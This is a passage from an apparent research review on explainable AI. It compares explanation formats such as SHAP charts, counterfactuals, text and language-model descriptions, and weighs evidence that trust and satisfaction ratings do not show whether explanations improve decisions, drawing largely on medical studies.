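Cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, is about how well the layout of information suits a task. *Adaptive cognitive fit* (2022) explains that a suitable layout takes less mental effort to use, so people make better decisions. If the layout doesn't suit the task, people first have to convert the information into another form. For example, a table is good for looking up the temperature on 3 May, and a line graph is good for seeing whether it got warmer over the spring, even if both contain the same numbers.

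The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues fit this theory, since showing the route as a coloured line reduced overreliance, but giving the same route as written directions did not.

The invented loan model from earlier in the report shows how this applies to explanations. It estimated a 0.35 risk of default for one applicant, compared with an average of 0.20. Suppose the bank refuses anyone above 0.30. A bar chart of the SHAP scores would show +0.12 for debt, +0.06 for a missed payment and −0.03 for long employment. A counterfactual explanation might be that with $9,000 of debt instead of $15,000, the applicant's risk would have been 0.29 and the bank would have granted the loan.

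| The applicant's question | Answer from the bar chart | Answer from the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| What raised my estimated risk the most? | Debt | None |
| Did anything count in my favour? | Long employment | None |
| What change would have got me the loan? | None | $6,000 less debt |

Whether the bar chart or the counterfactual is clearer depends on what the reader needs to find out. Someone checking whether the model gives debt too much weight needs the bar chart, but someone deciding whether to apply again would get more from the counterfactual.

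The same choice comes up between charts of the same scores. A waterfall plot starts at the average of 0.20 and places the scores end to end until they reach 0.35, showing how they add up. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, note that such plots convey more than a standard bar chart but may be less simple. If cognitive fit theory is right, the extra complexity is worthwhile only for readers who need to know how the scores combine.

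How well an explanation fits the task might also partly explain why earlier experiments disagreed. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes some that found weights more helpful and others that found rules more helpful. A rule such as "refuse if debt is above $10,000" makes it obvious what would change the outcome, while a list of weights makes it easier to compare how much each fact counts. An experiment that tests people on only one of these will tend to favour the form that suits it.

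People also differ in how they use the same display. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan and Wang, 2026) studied the strategies people use to predict a model's output from rows of data, either without an explanation or with one of two kinds of feature scores. The researchers programmed each strategy and compared its answers with those of participants. These programs matched people's answers better than standard machine learning models did, and the results suggested which strategies work. A chart with the right information can therefore still fail to help a reader who uses it in the wrong way.

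### Words, pictures or both

In 2021, Maxwell Szymanski and colleagues compared visual, textual and combined explanations among lay users and experts. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood the textual ones better, so their preferences alone would have been a poor guide to which form to use. They also understood the combined explanations better than the visual ones alone.

Later studies do not consistently favour text. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found no difference between text and graphs among non-experts, while participants with more expertise understood the text better. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared pictures, rules and ordinary language as ways to explain software that searches for the best settings for a task. It found that having an explanation made a difference but the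 format did not.

These results are compatible if "visual" and "textual" are too broad to be useful categories. Whether a graph or a text is easier to follow can depend on how simple or crowded each one is. The 2021 result concerns particular charts and texts, so it doesn't show that lay people always understand words better.

Szymanski's group returned to combined explanations in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (Szymanski, Conati et al., 2023), which studied a phone app for people with chronic pain. The 262 participants described a recent episode of pain, and the app recommended advice or exercises using rules written by specialists. A visual explanation showed which themes in the person's answers, such as negative emotions, had counted most towards the recommendation. A textual explanation gave the reasoning, for example that negative emotions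 make pain feel worse and that mindfulness can reduce them.

Participants first saw either the visual or the text explanation, and then both together. They strongly preferred the combination, but only their ratings of usefulness changed, not their ratings of other qualities such as trust, transparency and satisfaction. Adding text to the visual explanation helped more than adding the visual to the text. This difference may come more from content than from form, because the text gave a reason that the chart left out.

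The combined explanation also had an advantage because participants saw it second, when they already knew the app and half of the explanation. The questionnaire did not test whether people understood the explanations, so the study is evidence that people like combined explanations, and the 2021 experiment is better evidence that they improve understanding. People who enjoy thinking hard tended to trust the single explanations more than the combined one.

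### Showing what would change the answer

Counterfactual explanations of images can show information that heatmaps leave out. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested them on 118 people, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Participants saw 12 chest X-rays that a neural network had classified as showing pneumonia or not, half of them incorrectly. For each X-ray, they predicted the network's answer and then learned what it was.

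One group saw LIME heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output back through a network's layers to the pixels. The third group saw counterfactual images, which a second network made by altering each X-ray to flip the classifier's answer. This succeeded about 95% of the time. Participants moved a slider to blend the original X-ray into the heatmap or the altered image.

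People with counterfactual images made much better predictions than people with either kind of heatmap, by about 1.5 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the counterfactual group would outscore one from either heatmap group about 85% of the time.

Participants also described what they thought the AI based its predictions on. The right answer was cloudiness in the lungs. The counterfactual group's descriptions were significantly closer to this, scoring 0.85 standard deviations higher than the LRP group's and 0.66 higher than the LIME group's. People shown heatmaps often named other parts of the body, such as the spine, the armpits or the abdomen.

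Mertes and colleagues give much the same explanation as Colin and colleagues did for why heatmaps didn't help with images of foxes. The network used similar areas of the lungs whether or not it found pneumonia, so a heatmap could show which areas it used but not how much cloudiness it detected there. A counterfactual image shows the lungs with the cloudiness added or removed.

However, the prediction scores probably overstate the benefit, because a counterfactual image moves towards the answer the AI did not give. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the AI's answer must have been "pneumonia", and anyone who noticed this could work out the answer without judging the original X-ray. The written descriptions are less open to this objection, so they are better evidence that people understood the classifier.

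No group worked without explanations, so the experiment also cannot show how much of the gap came from heatmaps misleading people. Mertes and colleagues expect counterfactual images to help most when the model responds to texture, but are less sure about tasks that depend on an object's location. Their method exaggerates the changes, which helps beginners see them but might not suit a radiologist.

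People's sense of how well they understood followed the same pattern here. They were more satisfied with the counterfactual images than with either kind of heatmap. They were also more confident in their predictions, but only when those predictions were correct.

### How much detail to include

A very short explanation can leave people unsure what it means, while a long one takes more work to follow. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, looked for the best point between the two. They asked 280 people to rate explanations from a small neural network that classified loan applicants as good or bad risks. Each person saw one of three types:

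- Plain explanations named the facts that mattered most ("Because X, the prediction is P").
- Counterfactual explanations named a change that would have altered the prediction.
- Complex counterfactual explanations described changes that would leave the prediction as it was ("Even if X were different, but Y were different, the prediction is still P").

Each explanation mentioned one to three facts. Fewer than 75% of people found explanations with one fact understandable, compared with more than 80% for those with two or three. Two facts did slightly better than three. But people wanted more detail. About 35% thought one fact was enough, 50% thought two were and 60% thought three were.

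The evidence is weak for the "sweet spot" of two facts that Liedeker and colleagues describe. Their statistical test shows that ratings differed with the number of facts, but it doesn't show that two was better than three. The average also combines opposite trends. With each added fact, plain explanations became more understandable and complex counterfactual explanations became less so, while ordinary counterfactual explanations hardly changed. The best length therefore seems to depend on how hard each sentence is to follow.

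These results are preliminary and concern only how well people felt they understood the explanations. The network was right only 67% of the time, and participants didn't have to predict its output or decide whether to grant a loan. Someone who finds "Because of the loan's duration, the risk is high" clear may still not know how duration affects the model's output.

Other evidence suggests that length has drawbacks even when people can cope with it. In a 2018 experiment with 100 people by Narayanan and colleagues, longer explanations, repeated variables and more new concepts slowed people down or made them less satisfied, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). In Lage and colleagues' later experiment, discussed above, new concepts slowed people most.

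#### More detail for doctors

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested increasing levels of detail on 28 American clinicians, 17 of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. After one round without AI, they did four rounds of ten images with a neural network that was right 81% of the time, each adding something new to the display.

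The table shows changes from the round in which clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| What the display showed | Felt understanding | Diagnostic accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and probabilities | −0.29 points | +0.5 percentage points | +21% |
| The same, plus the tumour's location | −0.11 points | −7.3 percentage points* | +3% |
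| The same, plus areas of high and low confidence | −0.46 points* | −6.8 percentage points* | +55%* |

The clinicians found the most detailed display the least understandable and took the longest to use it. But their accuracy had already fallen in the previous round, when the display first showed the tumour's location, even though they found that version about as understandable as the diagnosis alone. How well they felt they understood a display was therefore a poor guide to how well they diagnosed. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a companion paper on the same 28 people, reports that adding the location also raised stress, though none of the additions significantly changed how mentally demanding the task felt.

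The drop in accuracy may not be due to the added detail. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so clinicians were more tired by the time they saw the detailed ones. If each round used new images, the later ones may also have been harder. In a round of ten images, each image counts for ten percentage points, so one extra mistake by the AI could explain a seven-point drop if most clinicians followed it. This is plausible because clinicians agreed with the AI about as often after the display added the location as before.

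The question about understanding was also narrow, since clinicians were asked only whether the AI's suggested classification was "intuitively understandable", not whether they understood why the AI had suggested it. Nobody tested what they had learned from the marked areas.

Extra information can confuse people. In a smaller interview study, *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (2023), ten clinicians saw a lung cancer patient's estimated risk of relapse, along with other patients whose records had influenced the estimate. Seven said that these examples confused or misled them, and only three understood how they worked as an explanation. Two recalled that the percentage alone had been clear. The examples raised the question of how the other patients were relevant to this one, which the display did not explain.

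### Explanations written by language models

A language model can describe a difficult chart in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this with seven charts and images from published work on explainable AI, including a heatmap of a circuit board and a SHAP chart of factory quality. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 language model, wrote a text for each that described what the AI was for, how to read the display and what it showed in this case. In an online experiment, 128 people saw all seven displays twice, once with the texts and once without, in either order.

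The texts raised agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Ratings rose for every display, and rose most among people who had seen the least XAI before.

The difference between displays was larger. Across both conditions, a biography with the influential words highlighted scored 4.26, while the SHAP chart of factory quality scored 3.32. That chart, a beeswarm plot, has a row for each feature, with a dot for every case. The dot's position shows the feature's effect and its colour shows the feature's value, so readers have to combine several kinds of information. Reading highlighted words takes much less work. But the two displays also covered different subjects, and people may have found biographies more familiar than manufacturing.

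Truss and colleagues measured only how well people felt they understood the charts. They didn't test that understanding, for example by asking whether a red dot on the right means that a high value raises the prediction. So we can't tell whether people could read the charts better or just felt more comfortable with them.

The texts also included information that wasn't in the charts. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol background information about each model and told it to include improvements in accuracy where these were available. The text beside the circuit board included how much heatmaps had improved inspectors' accuracy in Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment. That figure could easily make people feel better about the classifier without explaining how it works.

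#### Three formats for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested formats by their effect on decisions. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4, a language model first released in 2023, in one of three formats:

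- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short justification for each;
- a diagnosis with the reasoning set out step by step.

The table shows the change in accuracy compared with no AI. It also shows how often radiologists followed GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed |
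|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step format produced a significant improvement over no AI. It also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list and the step-by-step reasoning were each roughly 200 words long, so length alone cannot explain why their results differed so much.

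Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their results support this only when reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses whether GPT-4 gave its reasoning or just a single diagnosis. The list may have done badly because it looked complete, which could discourage radiologists from thinking of a sixth possibility.

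GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. It was right about one more patient out of 20 than with the single diagnosis, which could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant benefit. They note that this analysis excludes the patients for whom the advice made the most difference. A separate analysis that included all the patients and adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes still found a benefit from the reasoning (p = 0.016).

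The experiment therefore gives moderate support to step-by-step reasoning as a format, and stronger support to the combination of better reasoning and better answers. It did not test whether the radiologists understood the advice. They rated all three formats about equally helpful, although they used them differently.

### Features of form that the evidence supports

The best evidence is that an explanation is easier to understand when it directly shows what the user needs to know. For example, if the user needs to know which property of an image matters, an altered image can show this where a heatmap often cannot. This advantage applies to particular tasks, so it is consistent with Haag's finding that the type of explanation made no significant difference on average across many tasks.

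Reasonable evidence also supports putting a short text beside a chart for lay users. The text should explain what the chart means in the particular case, since the 2021 experiment found that lay users could misread a chart they liked. The evidence for leaving information out is more mixed. New terms and unexplained examples seem to make explanations harder to use, but people also find a single fact too little, and no study has established an ideal number of facts.

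Designers may have to choose between explanation formats that do well on different measures. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with help from a prototype chatbot. Decision trees took the least mental effort and flowcharts the most, while highlighted text was the most trusted and most popular format. The study detected no difference in diagnostic accuracy, although with so few clinicians it could have missed one. To find out which formats people understand, designers would have to ask users to predict the system's output for a new patient.

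## Do ratings of trust and satisfaction show that an explanation works?

Ratings of trust and satisfaction don't reliably show that an explanation works. They measure how people feel about an explanation, and people can feel the same whether or not it helps them. In one experiment, people were about equally satisfied with an AI that gave useful explanations and one whose explanations contained nothing new. In another, most people preferred the type of explanation that left them more likely to miss the AI's mistakes. Ratings are still the right measure for some purposes, such as finding out whether patients accept the information a system gives them.

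### The usual questionnaires

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale comes from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, who define satisfaction as how far users feel they understand the system. Users rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Some are about the explanation itself, such as whether it has enough detail or seems complete. The last is that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system. Researchers still use the scale, for example in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) and in Abarca and colleagues' 2026 study of DashAI.

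The original tests of the scale were small. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Eight statements worth at most 5 points each can total only 40, so the raters must have used a different version of the scale or a different scoring method. The bad explanations were sparse and partly false, so the test does not show whether the scale can detect an explanation that reads well but teaches the user nothing.

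Hoffman and colleagues drew up a list of statements for measuring trust, mostly adapted from older questionnaires. Two of them are "I am wary of the tool" and "I can count on it to be correct all the time." If an AI is right 80% of the time, a well-informed user should disagree with the second statement, so the highest possible trust score is not the best one.

People may also give much the same rating to every quality they are asked about. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of counterfactual explanations in 30 scenarios. Explanations that scored well on one quality, such as completeness, tended to score well on others, such as trust. The qualities may go together, or people may have formed one overall impression and based every rating on it.

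Studies often measure different things, which makes their ratings hard to compare. In *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) reviewed 73 papers, excluding studies of image heatmaps, and found 30 components of a "meaningful" explanation that researchers had measured. Many of these overlap because researchers use different names for similar qualities. Only 19 papers shared an evaluation framework, such as a questionnaire, with another paper in the review, and even those applied it in different ways. If explanations raise trust in one study but not in another, the difference may come from the questions participants were asked.

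### When more trust is a good result

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mainly of AI that does not generate text or images, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the paper's own guide, whichּ defines weak correlations as those between 0.1 and 0.3. Differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). The results also varied much more between studies than chance would produce.

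A correlation between how explainable people find a system and how much they trust it doesn't show that adding an explanation increases trust. In *Explanation matters* (Hamm, Klesel and colleagues, 2023), participants looked for forged signatures with an AI's help, and some also saw SHAP explanations. The explanations only slightly increased how explainable people thought the system was. But people who considered the system more explainable also trusted it much more and found it more useful. Some of them may have liked the system and rated everything about it highly.

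Even when an explanation raises trust, the increase is good only if the AI deserves it. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust, a person's belief about a system, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. According to the earlier accuracy formula for questions with two possible answers, an explanation that makes people follow right and wrong advice more often by the same amount helps only if the AI is right more than half the time. Trust ratings could rise equally whether people's decisions got better or worse.

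People can even trust a model more when its explanations are misleading. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with photographs of meals show that people can prefer the less helpful explanation. In one experiment, 183 people predicted a simulated AI's answers, and in the other, 65 people made their own decisions with its help. Everyone saw both types of explanation, one in each half of the session.

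| Task | Measure | Four similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's answer | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predict the AI's answer | Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predict the AI's answer | People who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Make own decision | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Make own decision | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
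| Make own decision | Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Make own decision | People who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |

People who made their own decisions trusted the AI more when it explained its answers with ingredient lists than with similar meals, but they corrected significantly fewer of its mistakes. The prediction task did not reveal this problem, because people did equally well on it with both types of explanation. Overall accuracy on the real decisions was also about the same, because the AI was right three-quarters of the time. If it had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored 70.5% with the similar meals and 64.5% with the ingredient lists.

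Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more effort to use, so people avoided studying them and accepted the AI's answer. People may also have judged the AI more competent because its explanations required more thought. In a follow-up, 11 people made the same kind of decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, the way researchers run a study can change which explanation people prefer.

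Ratings were a better guide to whether to show an explanation at all. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful (3.78 versus 3.26) and made correct decisions more often (74% versus 68%) than people who saw only its answer. However, only 19 people saw the answer alone.

### Feeling that one understands

In psychology, the "illusion of explanatory depth" is people's tendency to think they understand complex things, such as bicycles, better than they do. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP explanations produce this illusion. The model was a random forest that estimated borrowers' risk of default. In an online experiment, 107 people with university degrees studied a table of 16 loan requests, first with only the model's estimates and then with red and blue shading that showed the SHAP scores. They then described in writing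 how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. After each step, they rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

| Step | Average rating of own understanding |
|---|---|
| Studied the model's estimates | 4.33 |
| Studied the estimates with SHAP scores | 4.75 |
| Described how the model worked | 4.61 |
| Answered the questions | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.64 |

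On average, participants answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. Describing the model and taking the test did not significantly lower their ratings of their own understanding, but seeing their results did. A questionnaire given after a test that doesn't show people their results could therefore record high ratings from people who had just done badly. Among another 40 people, who took part over video with a researcher present, ratings fell earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, when they had to describe their understanding.

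People already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any SHAP scores, so the scores were not the main source of the illusion. The small rise to 4.75 may be partly due to extra time with the data, because no group kept studying the table without explanations. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with wavy lines, too, people's ratings were only weakly related to how well they understood the AI.

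### Explanations with nothing in them

If ratings measure the quality of an explanation, they should fall when the explanation has no useful content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction* with 189 Americans, who chose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. A pension calculator, which participants knew as an "AI agent", provided the best answers.

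In ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the right answer after making a choice. One group saw only the answer. Another group also saw a useful explanation, such as that someone with a long lifespan should start later to get higher monthly payments. The third group also saw an explanation, but an empty one, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run." Everyone then did ten more scenarios without explanations.

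In this test, people who had seen useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.87 years for those who had seen none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. Yet those two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

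Agreement with general statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent" had almost no relation to people's errors (correlation −0.07). Agreement that the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios was more closely related (−0.32), so specific questions seem to be better than general ones. But people answered after seeing their errors in the test, and those who had done well may have credited the explanations. Even on the specific statements, the ratings of useful and empty explanations did not differ significantly.

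### Trust ratings and behaviour

An explanation can also change how closely people follow an AI without changing how much they say they trust it. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV, saw a score from a simulated AI and gave their own score from 0 to 100. For three applicants, the AI's score matched the average judgement of six graduate students in work psychology. For the other three, it was 40% too low.

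Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as the applicant's English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same direction. It might show that a good final grade had counted strongly against the applicant. The researchers hoped people would compare the chart with the CV and notice the mistake.

The charts raised people's ratings of how well they felt they understood the AI from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, but had almost no effect on their ratings of trust. People stayed about equally close to the AI's accurate scores with or without a chart, but those who saw charts stayed significantly closer to its inaccurate scores. A researcher who looked only at the questionnaire would have missed this harm and concluded that the charts improved understanding without affecting trust.

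The trust ratings did carry some information. Average trust in the AI was higher when its scores were accurate (2.97) than when they were not (2.53), and people who trusted it more tended to stay closer to its scores. The finding about the charts comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The AI's errors were also unusually large and always in the same direction. Hunsicker and colleagues did not ask people for their own scores before showing them the AI's, so some people may have agreed with it independently.

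### When ratings are useful

An explanation cannot improve decisions if people refuse to use the system, and ratings may help predict whether they will use it. Hoffman and colleagues mention that doctors were unwilling to accept diagnoses from early medical AI without explanation, which led developers to add explanations. They also suggest measuring adoption directly, by seeing which system people choose. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because people who rate a system as useful may still not use it. Hamm and colleagues, for example, found a link between perceived explainability and perceived usefulness, which is a reason to expect adoption but not a measure of it.

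Satisfaction can also be part of an explanation's purpose. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI*, had 80 students play patients of a simulated diagnostic AI over six imaginary weeks. The AI first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, then changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease when the treatment failed. Students who saw the reasons for each decision were more satisfied than the others, mainly around the time the diagnosis changed. A general introduction to how the AI worked did not raise satisfaction during the six weeks, though students who received it felt afterwards that they understood the AI's method better. Satisfaction can matter for real patients' health because they may abandon a correct treatment if they do not accept the diagnosis.

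When a bank explains why it refused a loan, part of the aim is for the applicant to feel they have had a proper answer, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them. But the applicant may also need to challenge a mistake, and if an empty explanation satisfies them, they may never look for one.

### Measuring whether trust is justified

A trustworthy explanation must make people trust the AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong. It must also be faithful to the model, and users cannot judge this from the explanation alone. The invented ratings below, on a five-point scale, show why researchers should report trust separately for right and wrong outputs.

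| | Trust when the AI is right | Trust when the AI is wrong | Average if half the outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Persuasive explanation | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The persuasive explanation has the highest average rating, but the gap in ratings between right and wrong outputs is still 0.4 points. The explanation that exposes errors widens the gap to 1.4 points and slightly lowers the average. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 0.44 points, and the charts barely changed trust in either right or wrong outputs.

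To measure this gap, researchers need enough wrong outputs and an AI-only condition, as in tests of reliance. A third group given empty explanations would show whether the content of the explanations makes any difference. Researchers also need to measure reliance, since behaviour can change when ratings do not. To check how well people understand compared with how well they think they do, researchers can test them, show them their results and ask them to rate their understanding again, as Chromik and colleagues did.

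One questionnaire at the end of a short experiment would not measure how trust changes with use. Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating the questions, because a single strange mistake can make someone doubt a system that is usually right, and a good explanation of the mistake might restore their trust.

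## Do explanations help professionals in their own work?

Professionals usually say that explanations are useful, but adding explanations to the AI's answer has seldom made their decisions more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have often asked clinicians for their opinions or tested them on saved cases. Very few studies have followed people who use explanations in their normal work. In fraud detection, one team's conclusions about explanations changed completely when it reran an earlier experiment under conditions closer to the real job.

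### What 51 studies of clinicians found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems that read medical images. Feature attributions, mostly heatmaps, appeared in 37 of them. The table covers only the studies that measured an outcome directly, for example with a questionnaire or a diagnostic test. "Safety" means that explanations made clinicians less likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

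| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 (91%) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 (33%) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 91% for usefulness mostly reflects clinicians' own ratings. The much less favourable safety results come from what clinicians did when the AI was wrong. But six studies are too few for a firm conclusion. The two that found a benefit had only 10 and 16 participants, and both used unusual designs. One presented explanations for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of a heatmap. One of the negative results comes from the breast-ultrasound study by Rezaeian and colleagues, where the drop in accuracy may have had other causes.

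Small samples are a problem throughout this literature. The median study had 10 clinicians, and some had only one. Ud Din and colleagues marked down any study with fewer than 20 clinicians, and rated about 15% of the studies as having a low risk of bias. About two-fifths of the studies recorded clinicians' opinions, or had a few specialists look over the explanations, without testing whether diagnoses changed.

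### How a tally can mislead

These percentages, like those in Müller's review of heatmaps, don't reflect how large each effect was. They also mix two comparisons, because Ud Din and colleagues accepted accuracy studies that compared explanations with either an AI-only condition or no AI at all. A gain over no AI can therefore count as a success for explanations even if the AI's answer produced the gain.

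That happened with one of the review's best studies. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to judge whether the glioma (a type of brain tumour) in each of 25 brain scans was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind, or a lower-grade tumour. For each scan, the surgeons gave their own answer, could change it after seeing a neural network's answer, and could change it again after seeing a heatmap.

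| Stage | Average accuracy | Change from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 82.5% | |
| With the AI's answer | 87.7% | +5.2 points (p = 0.002) |
| With the AI's answer and a heatmap | 88.5% | +0.8 points (p = 0.35) |

Ud Din and colleagues count this as a positive result for accuracy, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. But 5.2 of those six percentage points came before the surgeons saw any heatmaps. The remaining 0.8 points amount to a fifth of one scan per surgeon and could easily be due to chance. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in their review.

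Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps didn't help because they left out information that a surgeon could use to judge whether the answer was wrong, such as reasons or clinical features. Unfaithfulness to the network is not an obvious cause, since the team compared 16 explanation methods and chose SmoothGrad because it scored highest for faithfulness.

The surgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement. Among four examples that Jin and colleagues published, a heatmap for a correct answer averaged 3.13 and one for an incorrect answer averaged 6.65. Surgeons who trusted the network only when its heatmap seemed plausible would have rejected the correct answer and accepted the incorrect one. These are only examples, and Jin and colleagues question the official diagnosis for the second scan.

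The surgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the network, so their answers became more like the network's. The network was right on 22 of the 25 scans (88%), and the surgeons' final accuracy was almost the same. To do clearly better, they would have had to catch some of the network's three mistakes without introducing new ones. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes surgeons made after seeing a heatmap were wrong.

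The heatmaps may have had less effect because the surgeons saw each one only after answering twice. Someone who had just decided to accept or reject the network's answer had little reason to reconsider. The experiment can't show what would happen if the answer and the heatmap appeared together, as they would in most software.

#### Who took part, and what they thought

The tally also includes people who were not clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues call Mertes and colleagues' experiment with altered X-rays the most rigorous in their review, and it is the strongest evidence for their view that counterfactual and other example-based explanations work better than heatmaps. But nearly all of its participants were lay people, and these 110 make up about one in eight of the 861 "clinicians" in the review.

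Another study's results look less favourable in its own paper than in the review. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025), 31 medical geneticists tried to identify rare conditions from 18 photographs of faces, first alone and then again with a neural network's help. One group saw only the probability the network gave to each condition. The other also saw heatmaps and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had influenced the network's output.

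Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points in the group without explanations and 3.1 points in the group with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the photographs that the network got wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 points in both groups. The explanations made geneticists less confident when the network was wrong but did not improve their answers. Ud Din and colleagues list the study as showing high satisfaction with the explanations, but Sümer and colleagues report that the geneticists liked seeing the probabilities and were sceptical about the explanations.

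### Explanations in working hospitals

Only four of the 51 studies took place during the care of real or nearly real patients. The best known is *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020). In the spring of 2020, hospitals in Southern California gave emergency doctors software that coloured chest X-rays according to the probability of pneumonia. The doctors could see the coloured image next to the ordinary one while treating the patient.

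Ud Din and colleagues report that the 45 doctors in this study did not change their diagnoses, and they present this as a real-world counterpoint to the promising results of experiments. The study is too limited to support that conclusion. It was observational and used a short survey about how easy the software was to use and whether it had affected the doctors' decisions, which cannot establish whether diagnoses became more accurate. The software also gave its answer through the coloured map, so nobody could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI.

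The doctors' comments do not suggest that they ignored the software either. Albert Hsiao, who co-wrote the paper, said in ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department* that emergency doctors found the algorithm useful in a quarter of their patients. He was apparently describing the same deployment. This is compatible with few diagnoses changing, because a doctor can find software useful when it confirms a diagnosis.

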